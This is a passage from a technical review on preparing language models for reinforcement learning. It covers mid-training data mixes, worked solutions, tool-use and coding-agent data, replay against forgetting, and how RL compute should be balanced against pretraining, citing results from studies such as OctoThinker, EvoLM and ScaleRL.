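Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach the habits through pretraining on material that was not about Countdown. They searched a collection of mathematical web pages for documents showing the habits, which were rare even there. A larger Qwen model rewrote these documents as questions, thoughts and answers. A control set used documents with little sign of the habits, rewritten in the same format. Each set had only 8.3 million tokens. After training on the first set, Llama improved under RL about as much as Qwen had,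 while the control set led to limited gains. Because the researchers told the rewriting model to include the habits in the first set, the result does not show that filtering existing web pages would be enough.

Gandhi and colleagues call these habits necessary for self-improvement, but Llama made some progress without them. A more cautious conclusion is that RL stalls early when a model rarely checks its work or changes course, and that a small amount of data can fix this. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea in ordinary mathematics. Before RL, a model trained on solutions it had written itself, using up to 64 different approaches. Average pass@64 after RL was 48.1% with 16 approaches, versus 44.2% for RL alone and 45.7% when the model first trained on its own correct answers without this variety. Because the model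 wrote the data itself, the gain probably came from using its knowledge in more varied ways rather than from learning new facts.

### Preparing Llama for RL on mathematics

School and competition mathematics also requires knowledge and procedures, and Llama needed far more preparation for it. *OctoThinker* compared the same two models under RL on moderately difficult mathematics problems. Qwen's correct answers lengthened steadily as its scores rose. Llama often gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

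The researchers then mid-trained copies of Llama on different data, usually 20 billion tokens, and gave each the same RL. Two of the corpora, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, were collections of mathematical web pages. Training on MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains under RL, but with FineMath-4plus the gains were small and the repetition continued. The subject of the text was therefore not enough to predict the result.

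Worked solutions helped under narrower conditions. Short solutions, at 10% of the mix, improved on web text alone only when the researchers also added 1% general instruction data. Long solutions, which could include self-correction and changes of approach, helped much more but made RL unstable. Answers suddenly became very long and scores collapsed. The researchers fixed this by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192. Poor results from RL may therefore reflect the training settings as well as the starting model.

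The final recipe had two stages. The first used 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. About 73% of this data was mathematical web text, 10% was general web text, and the rest was code and synthetic material. The second stage used 20 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its starting value. Its mix was 55% mathematical web text, 30% worked solutions, 10% instruction data and 5% general web text. In trials, results improved as the share of worked solutions rose to about 30%, then levelled off.

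The second stage had three versions, with short solutions, long solutions or both. At 3 billion parameters, the version with long solutions did best after RL and matched Qwen2.5-3B. This is good evidence that mid-training can fix a base model that responds badly to RL, but weaker evidence about what caused the improvement. Some of the long solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so Llama was partly learning from a stronger model. Several sets of worked solutions also drew on GSM8K and MATH, so they resembled the tests. The researchers leave open how much of the benefit came from the question-and-answer format and how much from the content.

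The full recipe used about 26,000 times as many tokens as Gandhi and colleagues' habit-enriched set. The experiments had different aims, so the ratio doesn't measure efficiency. But it fits the idea that a small amount of data can change how a model searches for an answer, while broad mathematical skill takes much more.

### Knowledge and the case for teaching it early

A pass/fail reward is a poor way to teach facts. If a model does not know that a dozen is 12, it has to guess the number, and guessing correctly doesn't help it learn how many ounces are in a pound. It has to guess each missing fact separately, whereas a single habit can help with thousands of problems.

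*PRISM* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that knowledge should come before RL. It compares RL on models from six families with and without mid-training. Without mid-training, most models stayed near zero on AIME competition problems even after RL. Including science data in mid-training also increased the later gains from RL by 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The science data probably taught methods as well as facts, but the result shows that preparation in math and code was not enough for science.

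In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied how much it matters to train on text about the right subject. They trained over 100 models from scratch, each with 1 or 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, then on up to 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and then used SFT and RL on mathematics problems. They call the second stage continued pretraining, but it does the same job as mid-training.

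Without the second stage, the model solved 6% of a corrected version of GSM8K after SFT. With a second stage of 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, it solved 19%. Without this stage, the model sometimes scored lower after RL than after SFT alone, for example on pass@16. RL generally helped more when the model had been trained on more mathematical text. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results on artificial word problems, where RL failed on settings that were nearly absent from pretraining.

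General text was a poor substitute for mathematical text. Qi and colleagues held the second stage fixed, varied the amount of general text, and scored each model after SFT by a vote among 16 of its answers. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 8% with 20 billion tokens of general text to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. In another experiment, increasing mathematical text from 2 to 32 billion tokens raised single-answer accuracy from about 5% to 12%, after which gains also levelled off. These thresholds apply to a very small model, and larger ones may keep benefiting beyond them.

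Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) asked in *Front-Loading Reasoning* whether developers should include reasoning examples in pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, which already included some mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from questions with worked answers. One of these models used a large, diverse collection, another used a smaller set of carefully chosen long solutions, and the third used both. All four then had SFT on the carefully chosen set, and two went on to RL. The table shows average scores.

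| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Large, diverse set | 64.1% | 46.7% | – |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

The benchmarks differ between columns, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. After RL, the model that had seen both sets led by almost 19 points on average. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 45.2%, compared with 12.3% for the model without reasoning data.

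Diversity mattered most in pretraining, and quality in SFT. Pretraining on the large set gave a much better base model than pretraining on the small one, but SFT on the large set worked badly. The three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45.0% after SFT on the high-quality set and about 31% after SFT on either larger collection. A plausible reason is that pretraining can cover many kinds of problem, while SFT more directly affects how the model writes its answers.

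Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot make up for leaving reasoning data out of pretraining, but they tested this only by doubling the SFT data for the model pretrained without it. That raised the model's score to 34.0%, still below the other three. The models pretrained with reasoning data had seen about 200 billion tokens of it. The extra SFT data contained less than 160 billion tokens, and probably far fewer, since that limit assumes every example filled the 32,000-token maximum. The experiment therefore shows that a modest amount of extra SFT was not enough, but leaves open whether the same reasoning data would have been less useful in a large mid-training stage. *OctoThinker* suggests that such a stage can close a wide gap.

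Some of the final gap may also come from damage during SFT. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of academic knowledge, the model without reasoning data fell from an average of 47% after pretraining to 39% after RL. The model that had seen both sets rose from 54% to 65%. The test format changed between stages, but a model that has never seen long worked answers may also be less able to use its knowledge when writing them. If so, early reasoning data helped partly by making later training less disruptive.

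### Procedures for using tools and writing software

Procedures are especially important for agents, models that act through tools over many steps. *SERA* (2026), a report on training coding agents, notes that a model which cannot reliably produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. The risk of an invalid call compounds over a long task, just like the risk of a wrong reasoning step. Agents can often retry a failed call, but a model that makes frequent formatting errors will still earn few rewards.

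Ordinary code teaches a model only part of what a coding agent must do. A finished program does not show how its author found the right file, ran a test or reacted to an error. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between static training data and the changing situations that agents face. It recommends mid-training on records that preserve the sequence of actions and results.

In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested mid-training for general tool use on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their 20.3-billion-token mix contained web pages, manuals and code, exercises generated from those documents, and complete examples of tool use. Models with and without this mid-training received the same SFT, and some then received RL in 526 simulated environments. The first two columns of results show accuracy on BFCL, which tests choosing functions and filling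 in their inputs. The last two show success on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies.

| Training | Function calling, 4B | Function calling, 8B | Customer service, 4B | Customer service, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 39.7% | 47.6% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 39.5% | 45.8% | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| Mid-training, then SFT | 50.3% | 51.1% | 12.2% | 14.8% |
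| Mid-training, SFT, then RL | 54.2% | 55.1% | 20.0% | 21.3% |

On function calling, RL helped only the models that had mid-training. All the models had trained on 100,000 examples of tool use during SFT, but this was apparently not enough for RL to improve the others. On customer service, RL helped with or without mid-training, and at 8 billion parameters the gain was slightly larger without it. So not every procedure has to be taught in mid-training, although the models that had it ended with higher scores on both tests. None of the models scored above zero on a separate set of web-search tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long searches need their own training data.

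They also tested parts of the data mix separately, using the 4-billion-parameter model with SFT but no RL. Adding complete examples of tool use to the raw documents raised the function-calling score to 47.6% but cut the customer-service score to 4.2%. Adding exercises based on the documents gave 44.7% and 9.0%. Only the full mix did well on both, with 50.3% and 12.2%. A model apparently needs to learn what tools do, when to use them and how to format a request, so knowledge and procedures are hard to separate here. Other language models wrote the exercises and many of the examples, so some of the gain may come from distillation.

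*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger recipe from NVIDIA for coding agents. Its 500 billion tokens of mid-training used the following mix.

| Data | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed code changes, with the issues and discussions behind them | 40.8% |
| Whole code repositories | 20.0% |
| Data repeated from pretraining | 20.0% |
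| Records of agents at work | 10.0% |
| Other long documents | 5.0% |
| Edit histories | 3.0% |
| Software build and test logs | 1.2% |

They trained on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough for most repositories and agent records. After identical SFT, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 64.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with mid-training and 60.7% without it. On a version covering more programming languages, mid-training raised its score from 55.8% to 62.8%. A 120-billion-parameter model, mid-trained on 280 billion tokens, improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a harder set of long tasks, but scored slightly lower on two of the easier sets.

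In a 100-billion-token trial, agent records made up only a tenth of the data but accounted for most of the gain. SWE-bench Verified scores after SFT were 59.7% without mid-training, 60.5% with natural data alone and 63.5% with agent records included. The records also helped when the agent used unfamiliar software. Across six programs that supply an agent's tools and instructions, the full mix raised the average score from 48.1% to 59.8%, compared with 49.9% for natural data alone.

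It also mattered which parts of those records the model was trained to predict. Singhal and colleagues' model scored 37.8% when trained to predict only the agent's actions, but 27.5% when also trained to predict the outputs of its tools, such as error messages and file contents. They suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs takes capacity away from learning what to do next.

These results are better evidence for preparation before SFT than before RL, because the only RL test was one short run on the smaller model. Singhal and colleagues also did not compare mid-training with using the same number of tokens for more pretraining or SFT. They report that success within three attempts rose along with first-attempt success in the 500-billion-token run, which suggests that RL would have more correct solutions to learn from.

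*IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that the available agent records cover a limited range of tasks and environments. Its developers used existing records and pretraining documents to generate over a million new tasks, ran an agent on each, and kept the valid, complete attempts. Producing training data for a new agent this way requires an already capable agent, and the method will produce the least data for tasks that current agents cannot complete.

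### Adding skills without losing old ones

Specialised training can erase general abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the *EvoLM* experiments, scores on general language tests gradually fell as a model was trained on more mathematical text. Mixing in some of the original pretraining data, a method known as replay, reduced this decline. Replay could also help with mathematics. Accuracy after SFT was 21.0% with 8 billion tokens of replay and 42 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 19.3% with 50 billion tokens of mathematics alone.

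The best amount of replay is uncertain. Qi and colleagues recommend about 5%, but that is a share of the original pretraining run. The same 8 billion tokens make up 16% of the 50-billion-token mix. Using 1.6 billion tokens gave 16.2%, worse than no replay, and using 16 billion gave 15.2%. This uneven pattern may partly reflect noise. Singhal and colleagues settled on 20% replay and saw no clear benefit from 40%.

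Replay did not fully protect a model when the learning rate was too high. At a low learning rate, 100 billion tokens of mid-training with replay lowered the MATH-500 score of NVIDIA's smaller model only slightly, from 79.7% to 78.8%. At a rate five times higher, the score fell to 61.7%. But low rates gave smaller gains on coding tasks after SFT. Singhal and colleagues used the higher rate for their smaller model and the lower one for the larger model, where they gave more weight to preserving general abilities. A developer who measured only coding would have missed the drop in math. Apart from forgetting, too much SFT can also leave less for RL to improve.

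### Judging preparation before RL

A model's scores immediately after mid-training are an unreliable guide to how it will respond to later training. In *OctoThinker*, models that had read 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the second did better afterwards. Among the 3-billion-parameter versions, the one with long solutions had the lowest average on four core benchmarks before RL and the best results after it. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, adding the high-quality set to the diverse one made no difference immediately after pretraining but was worth four points after SFT. (The SFT stage used the same high-quality set, so familiarity with those examples may explain part of that gain.)

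Qu therefore argues that mid-training should aim to prepare a model for RL rather than maximise its scores at that point. There is less agreement on how to measure this. *IQuest-Q1* scores base models by how well they predict held-out records of competent agents, which takes much less compute than running an agent. Singhal and colleagues tried similar measures and found that they improved with mid-training but did not track results after SFT closely enough to guide decisions. In one case, training on edit histories raised a model's rate of exact file reconstruction from 1% to 30%, but a gain in that one procedure does not establish how good an agent the model will become.

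Singhal and colleagues instead gave each candidate a short SFT run of 33 billion tokens, a third of the full length. This was more informative but still imprecise. For the full mix in the 100-billion-token trial, the gain on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.8 points after short SFT to 3.8 after full SFT, while the gain on the multilingual version fell from 8.2 points to 3.7. Each comparison was a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. A short RL run would test readiness for RL more directly, but it could miss a model that only starts to succeed later in training.

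## Can RL start earlier, and can preparation be overdone?

Most of the evidence so far favours preparing a model thoroughly before RL begins. The best-known evidence against this is AlphaZero, a board-game program that became stronger than its predecessor without imitating human games. If language models worked the same way, long preparation would waste compute, and imitating people might make the final model weaker.

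### How AlphaZero did without human games

*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how the Go program AlphaGo learned at first from databases of human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that DeepMind then trained from random weights on Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). After 8 hours of training in Go, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it later beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. In chess, it lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, a champion chess program. The network and the search had also changed since AlphaGo, so the gain did not come only from dropping imitation, but human games were clearly unnecessary.

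AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search guided by the network runs 800 simulations from that position, with more of them on promising moves. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the actual result. Every move therefore has its own training target, whereas a language model in ordinary RL gets one score for a whole rollout. These targets are also usually better than the network's own probabilities, because the search looks ahead.

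This works partly because board games have few possible moves. Go has 362, and AlphaZero's encoding of chess has 4,672, from which the program removes the illegal ones. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a randomly initialised model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of answering Beth's cookie problem with the single token "6", but only about a 1 in 10^47 chance of writing any particular ten-token line of working. Many different lines would do, but far too few to make writing one of them likely.

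The rules of a game are also exact, so the program can simulate any sequence of moves and score any finished game correctly. Mathematics and code come closest to this because a checker can test a finished answer, but it usually can't evaluate how promising a half-finished one is. Most other work has no reliable simulator or checker.

Self-play gives a model successes to learn from even before it has any skill. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so there is something to learn from the first game. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games close and their results informative. Maths problems do not adjust to the model's ability in this way, so a weak model may solve none of them and have no successes to learn from.

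AlphaZero also needed little compute to practice. It played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours on 5,000 chips, or about four seconds of chip time per game. Language models can't get experience with anywhere near so little chip time when a software task takes an hour or more.

### Experience without SFT

In a 2025 essay about an "era of experience", David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard RL textbook, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at what people already do but is unlikely to take it much further by itself. They add that good human data is running out in important fields. An agent's own experience avoids both limits, they say, because the agent generates more of it by acting, and it becomes more advanced as the agent improves. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their actions, with rewards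 based on measurable results in the world instead of a person's advance judgement of each action.

This is a better argument about where later progress will come from than about when RL should begin, because a model can learn from human text first and mostly from experience afterwards. Shen and colleagues, who cite the essay, ask how good the starting model has to be, since nobody yet has a practical way to do without one.

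R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek announced in January 2025, is the best-known attempt to shorten the preparation. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without SFT, and the share of 2024 AIME problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to over 70%. But R1-Zero skipped only SFT, and its base model had trained on almost 15 trillion tokens and already solved enough problems to give RL plenty of successes to reinforce.

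R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so for the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a small SFT stage with long worked examples, known as a "cold start". *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) says DeepSeek considers this stage necessary. "Useful" seems more accurate, at least for a base model that strong, because R1-Zero improved so much without it.

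### RL on unfinished models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and ran RL on each. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion for this model, so at that point it had seen about a fifth of the data in a normal pretraining run. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, even though the SFT model had trained on a worked solution to every problem.

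Even at a 2% success rate, RL had successes to learn from because each problem got 32 rollouts. If all problems were equally hard, nearly half of these groups of 32 would contain at least one success. The result therefore fits the coverage account, and mainly shows that a small model can reach the required level on easy problems sooner than people had assumed.

However, very early RL was unreliable. When RL started before 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve depending on the random seed, and the headline figures come from runs that worked. Training reward was almost the same in a good run and a bad one, so a developer would have noticed the failure only on held-out problems, where all of the bad run's reward came from formatting answers correctly.

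On MATH, the harder set of competition problems, RL alone stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. A larger model with 4 billion parameters started from a higher score but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining let RL alone match SFT. More than a billion of those tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model still learned from worked solutions, but during pretraining instead of SFT.

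The most surprising result is that pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when RL started directly from the pretraining checkpoint. In the standard sequence, SFT raised pass@32 substantially and RL then lowered it slightly, much as in other studies. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left RL to refine them, whereas a model without SFT had to find its own.

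They conclude that the narrowing effect comes from SFT, not RL. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone reached about the same pass@32 as the sequence with SFT, so the gain attributed to RL is one that SFT would otherwise have made. Yue and colleagues also found that Qwen base models overtook versions that had gone from pretraining to RL with no SFT in between. A simpler explanation is that RL raises pass@k when the starting model still fails many problems that are within reach, and can raise it only slightly otherwise.

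SFT lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. However, SFT alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one. Among recipes that used one solution per problem, averaging the weight changes from SFT and RL at each step gave the highest pass@32. This also preserved abilities outside mathematics, but it lowered pass@1.

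This does not mean that a developer should stop pretraining early. Bansal and colleagues continued every RL run until it stopped improving, without holding total compute constant, and checkpoints that were better before RL were generally better after it. Their RL runs took several days, as did pretraining. About a fifth of the pretraining data was mathematics, an unusually high share, so a model trained on ordinary web text would probably need more tokens to reach the same point.

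### RL inside pretraining

Another way to start earlier is to use RL on ordinary text, which has no questions or checkers but does have a known next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RPT, that stops a text partway through and asks the model to reason before predicting what comes next. If the text reads "16 people share 96 cookies, so each person eats", the model might work out the division and then predict "6". The model gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise.

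This gives RL an enormous supply of problems but takes a lot of compute. The method makes eight attempts at each chosen token. If each attempt contained 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model would generate 8,000 tokens to practise predicting one. At the earlier estimates of 8N FLOPs per rollout token and 6N per pretraining token, this would take more than 10,000 times the compute of ordinary next-token training on the same token. Dong and colleagues therefore used a small model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict.

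RPT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.4% to 23.8%. After further RL on ordinary maths problems, the model scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the same model without RPT, a difference of about 11 questions on a test of only 200. A control that continued next-token training on the same text scored 13.0%, but it is a poor comparison because that training had badly damaged the model before RL began. The starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and most of the text was mathematical, so the results left RPT's value for an ordinary base model unclear.

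Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, addressed this with a method that works on base models and gives more informative rewards. The model writes a thought before the next token, and the reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

reward = ln(probability of the actual token with the thought) − ln(probability without it).

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without generating a thought. If the copy gives "6" a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.8 after a helpful thought, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. If a misleading thought lowered the probability to 0.1, the reward would be about −0.7. Thoughts therefore receive different scores even when none of them makes the right token the most likely one, so far fewer groups are wasted.

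The researchers applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B and to a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, then gave each model and its comparison models the same SFT and RL. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | No RLP | More next-token training on the same text | RLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, before SFT and RL | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| 1.7B, after SFT and RL | 39.3% | 39.9% | 42.5% |
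| 12B, before SFT and RL | 42.8% | – | 61.3% |
| 12B, after SFT and RL | 65.3% | – | 68.1% |

Because RLP uses much more compute per token of text, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared it with next-token training at equal compute, using the smaller model. RLP on 170 million tokens scored 43.4%, against 38.0% for next-token training on 6 billion tokens from the same collection. This is the best evidence that the method itself helps. The researchers also ran a similar comparison with RPT themselves, in which RLP scored 42.9% and RPT 35.7%.

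But the larger model's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after SFT and RL, and on one average of repeated science tests the model fell behind. Ordinary post-training would evidently have taught much of what RLP did, perhaps including how to reason before answering a benchmark question.

Neither method started RL as early as AlphaZero did. The 12-billion-parameter model had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a related method in which the model predicts the next segment of text instead of the next token. Methods like these could matter most if RL runs short of problems whose answers can be checked, since any document can supply new ones.

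### When more SFT leaves a worse model after RL

If different teams handle SFT and RL, as is often the case at large companies, the SFT team will naturally try to deliver the model with the highest score. Kang and colleagues tested whether that is the right goal. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on different amounts and selections of SFT data. They then trained the models with RL on mathematics, using over a million GPU-hours for the whole project.

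In several cases, the model that scored higher before RL scored lower afterwards. Eight passes over the same SFT data used four times the compute of two passes and gave a higher score before RL, but a lower one after it. A Mistral model's score before RL kept improving through four passes of SFT, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. For Qwen3-4B, repeated SFT greatly raised the score before RL but left it lower after RL than if SFT had been skipped. Training on only the shortest solutions also brought quick gains that did not last, probably because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote and taught it little about harder problems.

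Repeated SFT probably hurts later RL by making a model's attempts at each problem too similar. GRPO learns by comparing those attempts, so it gets no signal from a model that always solves half its problems and never solves the rest. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1, but over 99% of its groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures. Memorisation can push a model towards always solving some problems and never solving others, and Cheng and colleagues' SFT on combined questions seems to have had a similar effect on unfamiliar relations.

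Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that would reveal this before RL, including pass@64 and the model's loss on held-out solutions, which rises when the model starts to memorise. The table shows how closely each measurement's ranking of the models matched their ranking by final score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measured after SFT | Llama, varying amount and passes | Mistral, varying amount and passes | Llama, varying examples | Mistral, varying examples |
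| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The first row also limits the case against SFT. A correlation of 0.7 or more means that models with higher SFT scores usually ended up better. Some repetition also helped, as two passes over half the data generally beat one pass over all of it, both before and after RL. The danger is choosing a model by pass@1 alone, or continuing SFT after held-out loss has begun to rise. Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because some examples are closer to the test text. Pass@64 works for that comparison, but measuring it takes far more compute, especially when answers are long.

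The study covered only mathematics and one RL algorithm. Its Llama and Mistral models were already instruction-tuned, so its results are weaker evidence of how much SFT a base model needs.

### When longer pretraining makes a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pretraining can also go on too long. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

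To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. At first, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed this growing fragility, but eventually it did not. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

Their mathematical model gives a reason. It treats pretraining as learning a series of features, strongest first, in a simple network of width d. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. It also gives noise of size γ something new to disrupt, which adds about 2dγ²σ. The feature is therefore worth learning only if

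σ > 2dγ².

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Features above the threshold improve the model even after the noise, while the weaker features that come later make it worse. Larger changes to the weights raise the threshold, so the harm begins earlier. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning delays the harm but may prevent the model from learning the new task properly.

This probably doesn't affect RL on large models today. Springer and colleagues left RL for future work, and they saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model's decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger one was trained on only about 430. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 170. Small models trained for a very long time, such as Llama-3-8B at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, are more at risk.

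RL may also do less damage than the fine-tuning they tested. It can work by changing very few parameters, and it left general abilities almost intact in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a 1-billion-parameter model improved faster under RL when it had been pretrained longer on mathematical text, up to 200 billion tokens. That is only about 200 tokens per parameter, so the result doesn't rule out harm from much longer training.

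### Will models learn skills on the job?

A different objection is that preparation works but may not remain useful. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel criticised the growing industry that builds training environments for individual skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, building in these skills beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

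Patel's example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks that change from day to day. A person can learn them from a brief explanation and some practice, without anyone building a training pipeline.

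One reply is that even if every copy of a model could learn to use a browser on its own, it would be more efficient for the developer to teach the skill once. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. That seems right, and it suggests that developers should teach widely shared skills and leave models to learn company-specific ones later.

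With today's RL, a model needs considerable preparation before it can learn on the job, contrary to another of the dilemma's premises. A model that can't operate a terminal, for example, will rarely complete a software task, so it will have few successes to learn from. A model that could learn from a colleague's explanation, as the biologist's trainee can, would depend less on early successes, but it would still have to understand the explanation. Training on many varied environments might even make a model good at learning new ones, though the weak transfer between skills in small experiments gives some reason to doubt this.

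Others reply that developers need built-in skills only until they have an AI researcher good enough to invent a better way of learning. In 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could invent one, and noted that such a researcher would not need to make PowerPoint slides. Patel also expected learning on the job to improve gradually and thought it might take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. If so, the skills developers build in now would be useful for years, even if models can eventually do without them.

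## How should a fixed budget be divided?

To divide compute between pretraining and RL, a developer needs to know how much the final model would gain from slightly more of each. If an extra unit of compute helps more in one stage than in the other, moving compute to that stage improves the model, so the two gains are equal at the best split. Researchers have measured the returns to pretraining for years, but they began measuring the returns to RL much more recently, and most RL studies take the base model as given.

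### How performance rises with RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly on mathematics problems. They tracked success rates on 1,000 held-out problems and found that these followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the RL compute spent so far, R is the success rate at that point, and R_0 is the success rate before RL. A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues recommend. At that value, a model makes 20% of its total gain by half of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Doubling the compute again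 adds only about 4% of the total gain.

The formula can forecast a long run from its first part. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and extended the curve to 100,000. The results followed the forecast closely and levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss, predicted the same run much less accurately.

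| Part of the run used for the fit | Ceiling from a power law | Ceiling from the S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100% | 64.5% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 74% | 64.5% |

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and larger batches had the same effect. A recipe that looks better in a short run can therefore be worse in a long one. Most of the other choices Khatri and colleagues tested changed how fast the model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself.

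The ceiling also depends on the base model. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. This suggests that a better base model can replace a lot of RL, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain each model. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work a law that covers both pretraining and RL.

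### Pretraining and RL in the same experiment

Shen and colleagues fitted such a law using chess, where even small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. This made it practical to repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only sequences of moves, written with a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

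SFT then taught the models to reason in moves. Each example listed several ways a game might continue from a given position, followed by the one a chess engine judged best. In RL, the models solved puzzles that each had a single correct line of play. A model chose a move, the program played the opponent's reply, and the model earned a reward of 1 only if it got every move right. Shen and colleagues ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

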